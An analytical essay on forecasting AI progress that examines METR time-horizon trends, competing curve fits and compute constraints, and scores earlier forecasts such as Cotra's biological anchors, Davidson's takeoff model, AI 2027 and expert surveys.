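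A forecaster who is unsure whether growth will continue at full speed or stop suddenly can use a damped trend, as business forecasters often do. In a damped trend, growth continues but its rate shrinks by a fixed percentage each period. Suppose the time horizon has been doubling three times a year, and the number of doublings falls by 10% every year, starting with the coming year. The seven doublings needed to reach a working year then take about 34 months instead of 28. With a 20% yearly fall, they take almost four years. With a 30% fall, the total approaches seven doublings but never reaches it. A few years of data could hardly distinguish a 10% fall from no slowdown at all, but a 30% fall should show up much sooner.

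## Checking whether the AI trend is slowing

METR's time horizon series is the obvious place to look for a slowdown. It covers about seven years, but it has few models from the early years, the latest measurements have large errors, and the growth rate changed in between. Depending on the curve they fit to it, people have found a plateau, steady growth or acceleration.

### How the starting date changes the doubling time

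METR fits its trend in two stages. It first estimates each model's horizon from that model's successes and failures. It then takes the logarithms of the leading models' horizons and fits a straight line through them:

log(horizon) = a + b × (release date)

doubling time = log(2) / b

The first stage doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons onto a line. But the slope depends on which models METR includes. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

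Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and a forecaster wants to know when one will reach 167 hours, about a working month. That is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings.

| Models used | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |

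Using the long window instead of the short one more than doubles the wait. The long window includes more years of evidence, but it averages a slow period with a fast one, so it may describe neither. The short window fits the recent past better, but people only began starting it in 2024 after they saw growth speed up. A forecaster who always starts the trend line at the latest change in growth will treat every chance run of strong models as a new trend.

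The measured doubling time also depends on the tasks. For models since 2024, it was 109 days on METR's old set of tasks and 89 days on the new set, which has more long tasks and leaves out some flawed ones. METR didn't rerun its oldest models on the new tasks, so both versions of the full series use the same estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

In March, METR lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% after correcting a modelling mistake. METR (2026) warns that the results are becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models succeed at more of the tasks. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which adds one month to the wait at the fastest rate and two at the slowest. This is small compared with the effect of the window. However, the correction changed earlier models' horizons less, so the true doubling time since 2024 is probably a little longer than 89 days.

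### The sigmoid that put the turning point in 2025

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the most direct claim that the trend has already started to slow. METR had said that a sigmoid fitted to its data would reach its inflection point only in the distant future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted one to the 15 leading models up to November 2025 and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025.

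A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the curve's inflection point and had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the tasks used. If the curve passes close to GPT-5's time horizon, the curve's ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

They also propose a reason for a plateau. In their account, the gains from training larger models on more data were running out by late 2024, but companies had begun training models to reason at length before answering, and this kept the overall trend going. Their second model treats the two abilities as multiplying each other:

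horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, "base" and "reasoning" each follow a sigmoid over time, and "reasoning" is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about multiplying several sigmoids whose inflection points are evenly spaced. Well before its inflection point, each sigmoid grows almost exponentially, so the product of k of them grows at k times the rate of one. Each sigmoid that levels off lowers that multiple by one. With two sigmoids, the multiple starts near 2, falls to about 1 between the inflection points and ends near 0. The product therefore grows quickly for a long time and then stops growing, unless somebody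 adds another sigmoid.

The theorem is correct, but it describes growth that slows at every stage. On a logarithmic graph, the product can only bend downwards, whereas METR's series bent upwards in 2024. The fitted model can bend upwards because its reasoning term switches on partway through and starts from 1 instead of near 0. So the theorem shows how separate advances can combine to produce a long period of growth, but it doesn't explain the speed-up that the fitted model was meant to account for.

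The model also doesn't predict whether another advance will come. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they built the plateau into it, and that experts in the field have to judge how likely another advance as large as reasoning is. Curve fitting can't answer that question, which is the same one Alexander raises about new paradigms.

### Why the errors aren't comparable

Ge and colleagues compare five curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and METR's horizons. The gaps seem to be in minutes, so the square root of this error gives a typical miss in minutes.

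| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid looks far better than METR's exponential by this error measure, but Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise that error. METR instead fitted its line to minimise squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which measures misses as ratios.

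The two scores can rank the same misses in opposite orders. Suppose a curve predicts 2 minutes for a 4-minute model and 120 minutes for a 137-minute model. The first prediction is half the true value, while the second is only 12% too low. The squared errors are 4 and 289 in minutes, but 0.48 and 0.018 in natural logarithms. Scoring in minutes therefore gives the latest few models the most weight, while scoring in logarithms gives a factor-of-two miss the same weight on GPT-2 as on GPT-5.

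The last row also shows that the scores depend on what each curve was fitted to, as well as on its shape. A product of exponentials includes METR's simple exponential as a special case, so if both were fitted to the same quantity, the product's error could never be larger. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on individual tasks, not to the horizons themselves.

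They admit that the comparison is unfair, that some of their curves have extra parameters, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. A fair comparison would hold out the newest models, fit each curve to the rest, and score all the curves on the held-out models in the same units. There are only 15 models, so holding out even three would leave little data to fit.

### What the next models showed

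METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the preprint. In May, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Both estimates are far above a ceiling of four and a half hours. Some of the gap comes from METR's newer tasks, on which GPT-5 has a time horizon of about three hours, but adjusting for that would raise the ceiling only to about six hours.

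The seven-month exponential also did badly. Starting from GPT-5's two to three hours in August 2025, it predicts roughly four to five and a half hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6 scored more than twice that. The sigmoid forecast was worse, but neither curve predicted the speed-up.

The two-sigmoid model has held up longer because the plateau it predicted comes after mid-2026. METR's November update counts against it, since the exponential trend was continuing on tasks a computer can check. But that update came only five months after the supposed inflection point for reasoning, when a sigmoid is still rising quickly. Another year of results would be a much stronger test.

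Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth remains plausible. Their claim about fragility still holds, because one wrong sigmoid doesn't prove that the next slowdown is far away. But the paper's conclusion says the increase "is not exponential", and the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The later measurements are a serious problem for that stronger claim.

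### Why early data say so little about the ceiling

METR rejects sigmoid fits because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. The formula for a sigmoid shows why. If the ceiling is C, the growth rate is r and the inflection point is at time m, then:

horizon = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Long before the inflection point, this is almost exactly C × e^(−rm) × e^(rt). The ceiling C and the inflection date m appear only in the product C × e^(−rm), so you can't estimate them separately from early data. If you double the ceiling and delay the inflection point by one doubling time, the early curve hardly changes.

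The formula also shows how large the first signs of slowing would be:

shortfall below the exponential = horizon / ceiling

When a horizon is at 10% of its ceiling, the sigmoid is only 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point it is 50% below, or one doubling behind. With a four-month doubling time, AI could get halfway to a permanent ceiling and be just four months behind the trend.

METR's measurements are much less precise than that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper bound is 13 times the lower, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress. A ceiling of 120 hours would have put Opus 4.6 only about 10% below the exponential, a gap too small to detect. So METR is right that its data show no slowdown, but the data wouldn't show one until it was well under way.

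### Why METR distrusts readings above 16 hours

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence about where it would start to fail. The results can therefore show that the model's horizon is long, but not precisely how long.

The times humans need for long tasks are also uncertain, because most are estimates. A statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measurement. A threefold error equals about 1.6 doublings, or just over six months of progress at a four-month doubling time, though errors in individual tasks partly cancel out.

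Running the same tasks again helps less than it might seem, so METR needs more long tasks rather than more attempts at the ones it has. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that an AI's repeated attempts at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

Such tasks are hard to build. A commenter in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, because it involves colleagues, background knowledge and changing goals. The commenter suggests that METR could have AI judges estimate difficulty or could use records of real work, but notes that many of the new measures wouldn't be in human hours. A forecaster would then have to join two different measures, and a bend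 in the trend at the join might come from the switch in measures instead of from AI progress.

### Four curves that fit the same data

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with item response theory, a method from exam statistics that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Here the models are the students and the tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a person, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

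Moss then modeled ability over time in four ways: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which means accelerating growth; a power law, which can curve up or down; and a curve that levels off. All four predicted results left out of the fit about equally well, but their forecasts were very different.

| Curve | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
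|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The three rising curves give dates within ten months of each other for the one-month horizon, but more than two and a half years apart for the 125-year horizon. These dates are outdated because the analysis includes no model newer than GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Later models fit the rising curves better than the one that levels off, but they don't settle which rising curve is right.

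Moss also tried a curve that reaches an infinite horizon on a particular date. He started with a range of possible dates, and fitting the curve to all the data barely changed that range. Anyone who claims that METR's data indicate such a date is therefore relying on their starting assumptions. The power-law fit suggested acceleration and gave no support to growth slower than exponential, but the levelling-off curve fitted about as well, so that result depends on the choice of formula.

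Two of the replies came from people who work with METR. One of them pointed out that the analysis left out models from before 2024, and guessed that the full series would favour a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. Moss added the older models and again found little difference between the fits, although no single smooth curve fit the change in speed well.

The replies found a clearer problem with his claim that METR overstates its 80% horizons about tenfold. Moss had said that METR's figures describe a task of average difficulty for its length, when people care about a random task of that length. He withdrew his description of METR's figures after METR's researchers explained their method. One of them had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as high as METR's, not ten times lower. Much of this gap may come from how the two models treat tasks without measured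 human times. The dispute affects the starting level more than the growth rate, but in Moss's tables, switching from the average task to a random one still delays the one-month horizon at 80% success by 11 to 20 months.

### Whether human hours are an even scale

A straight line on METR's graph is useful only if each doubling of task length is about equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR had assumed a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, which they replaced with a flexible curve. They found that tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

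Their curve predicted held-out results better than their baseline, a version of METR's method, on all 12 scores. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods differed little for the strongest models.

When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, without converting them to hours, the result almost exactly matched METR's original graph. The 2024 speed-up therefore appears in the ability scores too, which suggests that it wasn't just AI crossing this easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

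Their result matters more for the future. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises with task length at the same rate for tasks of 50 or 500 hours as it does for tasks of 1 to 16 hours. If there is another range where difficulty barely rises, horizons could increase sharply with little real improvement in the models, and if there is one where it rises steeply, horizons could stall while models improve as fast as ever.

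OpenAI's records of its own research give a rough check outside the benchmark. Between March and October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March | October | Increase |
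|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's recent trend, though from a much lower level. The 80% horizon hardly grew. This helps explain why Naam, who uses 80% success, finds that real-world progress from June to October was much slower than the benchmark trend. METR says its own 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so if the OpenAI pattern holds, reliability on real work is lagging in a way the benchmark doesn't show.

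The curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures extend it to tasks far shorter than those in either group. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. Still, a forecaster who cares about AI working unsupervised should use the 80% row, while one who cares about AI helping researchers who check its output might reasonably prefer the 50% row.

### Curves that bend upwards

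Faster-than-exponential forecasts have the same weaknesses as sigmoid forecasts. The timeline model behind AI 2027 gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal argued in a critique of the model that this curve had little support in the data and largely determined the model's forecast.

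If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take:

time = 10d × (1 − 0.9^n)

However large n is, the total never exceeds 10d. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

| Doublings needed | Constant four months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 14 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
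| 30 | 120 months | 38 months |
| No limit | Never | 40 months |

One of titotal's main objections was that with such a curve, the measured horizon of today's AI systems barely affects the forecast. Suppose the target is 10 doublings away. If today's horizon were a million times shorter, the target would be about 30 doublings away, yet the forecast would be only a year later.

Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the upward bend. One argument for it is that an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must bend upwards at some point. Another is that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

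These are decent reasons to expect the trend to bend eventually, but they don't show that it has begun to, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter rather than 2% or 20%. The choice hardly matters for near targets, since the two columns differ by less than two months over 3.4 doublings. It matters a great deal for distant targets, where METR's data help least.

Newer evidence for acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the company's recent pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

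A single large jump can look like a faster trend. If one unusually good model puts a company a year ahead and progress then continues at the old rate, later points form a line parallel to the old one. If the rate itself has doubled, the gap keeps widening. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that Anthropic's public models could fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. METR had scores for three of those, all better than any public model, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

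Three models from one company are useful evidence, but a year of faster progress is a short record. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. Even a lasting change from one steady rate to another would not show that progress keeps accelerating, so an argument for the 10% curve would need evidence of the rate rising again.

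### How long the inputs can keep growing

Because a slowdown appears so late in horizon data, a forecaster should also look at the funding and other inputs that drive the growth. An impending shortage of one of them could give some warning before horizon growth slows.

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that companies could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of the decade, roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, with electricity and chip supply as the tightest constraints. A 10,000-fold increase between GPT-4's release in 2023 and 2030 is 3.7-fold a year, almost the same as the 3.6-fold growth in training computation that Epoch has measured. By this estimate, the present rate could continue until about 2030 but not much longer. The estimate is more than two years old, and companies' building plans have changed a lot since.

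Spending gives a similar date. The industry spent roughly $600 billion on equipment in 2026. If that doubled every year, it would reach $9.6 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world economy. At 50% growth a year, it would reach $3 trillion, which is conceivable only if AI revenue also grows enormously.

Suppose AI companies use 10% of the world's advanced chip capacity, their use doubles each year, and total capacity grows by 20% a year. After four years they would use 77% of it, and their use could then grow only about as fast as capacity. If better designs also make each unit of capacity 1.5 times as productive every year, growth in computing power would slow from 3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

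The next table shows how this might affect the time horizon if algorithms now improve 3-fold a year, the horizon currently doubles every four months, and the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of effective compute.

| What happens | Yearly growth in effective compute | Horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing slows | 9-fold | 4.0 months |
| Chip supply limits computation | 5.4-fold | 5.2 months |
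| Algorithmic progress also halves | 3.1-fold | 7.7 months |

Even with both problems, the horizon would keep growing at close to its pace before 2024. A chip limit would therefore be a reason to use a longer doubling time after 2030, not to assume a plateau. But it's doubtful that the horizon's growth is proportional to growth in computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause Anthropic's speed-up, so the horizon can evidently change pace for other reasons.

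The 2024 speed-up may have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies began by using a small share of their computing power for it, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, the computing power used for it can grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this will slow the trend again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no such slowdown on checkable tasks, but the prediction covers another year.

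METR also looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold back progress over the following 12 months. But METR had little confidence in this conclusion, its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

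## How earlier AI forecasts of both kinds have turned out

Nobody can yet score forecasts of transformative AGI by 2043, and even the result in 2043 may be weak evidence of which forecast was better. If transformative AGI hasn't arrived by then, that will favour Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate of 0.4% over a rival estimate of 20% by odds of only about 5 to 4, because both forecasts imply that it probably won't arrive.

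For now, people can only score forecasts of intermediate developments, such as growth in computing power, test results and AI companies' revenue. Most of these forecasts come from people who extended a trend or relied on their judgement. None of the scored forecasts below was made by multiplying the probabilities of a list of requirements, so Silver's forecast about Trump is still a better test of that method than anything in AI. Forecasters have also rarely tried both that method and extending a trend on the same question.

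### Cotra's biological anchors

Yudkowsky attacked Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors. It combines a trend, the growth of effective compute, with a requirement, the amount of computation needed to train AGI with 2020's algorithms. In the report, AGI becomes affordable when the trend reaches the requirement.

Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra took several guesses from biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The largest, about 10⁴⁵ operations, counted all the computation in every animal brain in evolutionary history. She gave each guess a weight and averaged them. The resulting median was about 10³⁵ operations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, had needed about 10²³, so effective compute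 had to grow a trillion-fold. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is:

t = 12 / log₁₀(g)

Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Using Epoch AI's data, John Crox found in a 2025 report card that it had grown about 10.7-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's review of her forecast. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200%. The table corrects one input at a time. Its figure of 2.8 for computation follows from her figures for effective compute and algorithms.

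| Inputs | Computation | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to grow a trillion-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only computation corrected | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3.0-fold | 8.4-fold | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes nine of the ten years of error. Cotra's actual median was in the 2050s, later than the 2042 in the top row, partly because her model doesn't keep growth constant for the whole period.

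The table also shows why her strange-looking biological guesses mattered less than critics expected. If her estimate of the requirement were ten times too high, the forecast would be about two years too late at her growth rate and one year too late at the measured rate. But an error in the growth rate compounds every year, so after ten years the gap between 1.3-fold and 3.0-fold annual progress is a factor of about 4,300.

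### How the estimate of algorithmic progress went wrong

Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They found that by 2019 the best program needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, a 2012 program, to perform equally well, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra lowered this rate to 1.3-fold for AGI because image-recognition researchers could aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test, which nobody could do for AGI. She also thought AGI might require separate progress on several problems, such as vision and movement.

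Both reasons were sensible, but later research showed that measured progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Researchers had already found most of the easy efficiency gains on tasks like AlexNet's, while the hardest tasks had much more room for improvement. Without her adjustment, the wait in the top row would have been about 18 years instead of 22, so the choice of evidence caused slightly more of the error than the adjustment did.

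Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other main one. The blogger nostalgebraist complained at the time that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates.

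A range of estimates for algorithmic progress would have helped. If Cotra had given equal chances to 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and 3.0-fold progress a year and kept her figure for computation, the requirement would have been reached in 22, 18 and 13 years respectively, so the forecast would have included a one-in-three chance of reaching it by 2033. The published model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time of Alexander's review.

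### What corrected inputs do to Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a related model in which AI speeds up its own development. Alexander says this moved the median from 2053 to 2043, and that Epoch AI's numbers then move it to 2030, in line with current opinion.

*Takeoff speeds update* makes this recalculation and also arrives at 2030, but it shows that the growth rates account for only part of the shift. It uses slightly different figures, with effective compute growing 12-fold a year rather than Davidson's original 2.5-fold.

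| Inputs | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | About 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |
| Both changes, mean forecast | 2030 |

AI systems from 2024 could already do an estimated 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, AI needs about a million times more effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them. If today's systems are already partway through that increase, full automation requires about 2 × 10³² operations instead of 10³⁶. By the post's own account, the 2.5% is hard to support with data. Measured growth alone moves the forecast to 2034, and the rest of the shift depends on a judgement about what AI could already do.

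### Disputes over the report card

Alexander thinks Cotra had the right method but got one number badly wrong, and he is encouraged that fixing one or two inputs would have given a valuable forecast. But the report card covers only the inputs. No one has trained an AGI, so the estimate that it takes 10³⁵ operations is untested. A corrected date of 2030 that matches other people's forecasts might also be wrong for the same reasons as theirs.

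David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific objection to Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, and Alexander repeated it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's evidence included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, and how much computation a graphics chip does per watt. Most of those comparisons have little to do with the state of algorithms in 2020 and would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later.

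Cotra's model starts counting algorithmic progress in 2020. If its estimate had described the algorithms of 2000 instead, 20 years of progress would have reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 190 at Cotra's rate, or 3.5 billion at the rate Epoch AI measured. Progress probably wasn't that fast before 2020, but correcting the growth rate still makes the arbitrary starting date a bigger problem.

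Other critics object to averaging guesses that have no clear connection to AGI. Multiplying rough estimates works well when each is off by a small factor, because some errors cancel. Five estimates that are each wrong by a factor of two typically give a product that is wrong by a factor of less than five. A guess with no connection to the true quantity could be wrong by any amount. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. That shows the weights don't matter much, but all the guesses could still be too high, or all too low.

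Commentators also disagree about whether models that reason at length before answering broke the pattern. One critic argues that the increase in training computation for GPT-5 was much smaller than for earlier GPT generations, so its improvement must have come from something outside Cotra's model. Alexander considers this a small deviation in a quantity she wasn't measuring. A commenter partly agrees with him, because letting a model reason for longer quickly becomes expensive and matters much less than the many tenfold increases in training computation. Yudkowsky's either-or argument for a date before 2050 doesn't depend on who is right.

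Even the 200% figure for algorithmic progress is uncertain, and Epoch AI fairly describes this input in the title *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *Catch-up algorithmic progress* proposes a far higher rate for models that match an earlier leading model's capabilities. A commenter objected that this result comes mostly from including models such as Grok 3, whose makers used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms.

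### How AI 2027 did in its first year

Cotra expected steady growth, but growth was faster. *AI 2027* predicted that growth would speed up, and its predictions were ahead of events in the first year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment from early 2026, compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress overall had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

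The scenario, published in April 2025, had AI go from full automation of coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or December 2027 to May 2029. The authors arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff.

The score depends on how one averages. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, but the 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, and the authors didn't want those seven to dominate because they themselves were more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power would achieve. Averaging by category is a reasonable choice, but it lowers the score by almost 20 percentage points.

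Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. AI agents that could order a meal or edit a spreadsheet existed but struggled to become popular, while coding agents spread quickly. The forecast put the leading company 3–9 months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was at most two months.

When Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again in August 2026, they put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. They had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so this score isn't directly comparable to the earlier one. The scenario's early-2026 section, about the automation of coding, was accurate. The mid-2026 section was less accurate. China hadn't combined its AI projects, and American companies' security was weaker than predicted. The largest numerical error was in how many people would consider AI an important issue.

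Some of the shortfall comes from a revised starting point. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than it previously believed. In a reply on its blog, it said that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for early 2025, despite significant progress in between. The grade on that measure was therefore arguably too harsh.

Most of the scenario's acceleration happens in 2027, so these grades mainly test its early stages. Opinions of the forecast have also changed quickly. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he chose a median of 2030 to allow for unknown problems. In August 2026, he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November, he and his co-authors expected a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

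### Forecasts for 2025 and Cotra's own scores

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results of a survey about AI in 2025 that 421 people answered in late 2024 and early 2025. Most of them had short timelines, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
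| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

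The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Some forecasters had an advantage because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which immediately raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. Those who underestimated Cybench scores often hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability.

People who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as people with later dates. Someone with long timelines may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that they measure what matters, as Erdil does. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore doesn't show whose AGI date is right.

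Cotra finished third in the survey, but she still criticised her answers when she scored them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also underestimated annualised revenue, predicting $17 billion when the survey's result was about $30.5 billion.

Much of the error in Cotra's revenue forecast came from the starting figure. The survey gave her a figure of about $4.5 billion for annualised revenue at the end of 2024, but actual revenue was probably around $6.4 billion. She forecast 3.8 times the survey's figure. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have given $24 billion, which is still too low, but by about a fifth instead of nearly half.

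In January 2026, Cotra also forecast a 24-hour METR time horizon by the end of the year. The long-run trend suggested a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. By early March she thought her forecast had been much too conservative, according to a Planned Obsolescence (2026) post. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once each, and she now guessed that the real horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. In November, according to The Information, the newest models could do work that takes a person about a working week, which would already be well above her original median of 24 hours.

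She had also predicted whether ten specific tasks would be within AI's reach by the end of 2026, giving five easier tasks an 80% chance each and five harder ones 20% each. She judged these predictions as of 13 August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

| Field | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player of Slay the Spire 2: not done |
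| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a 100-guest wedding: far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video: close | Make a film good enough for a festival: not done |
| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour game: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour game: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | Write a paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

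Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the number reached supports only a smaller adjustment. Her probabilities implied that five of the ten would happen by the end of the year. At an even rate, three would have happened by 13 August, and three or four had. The order in which they happened is more informative. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while party planning was only roughly on schedule. She noted that tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so her list probably makes progress look more general than it was.

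### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
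|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

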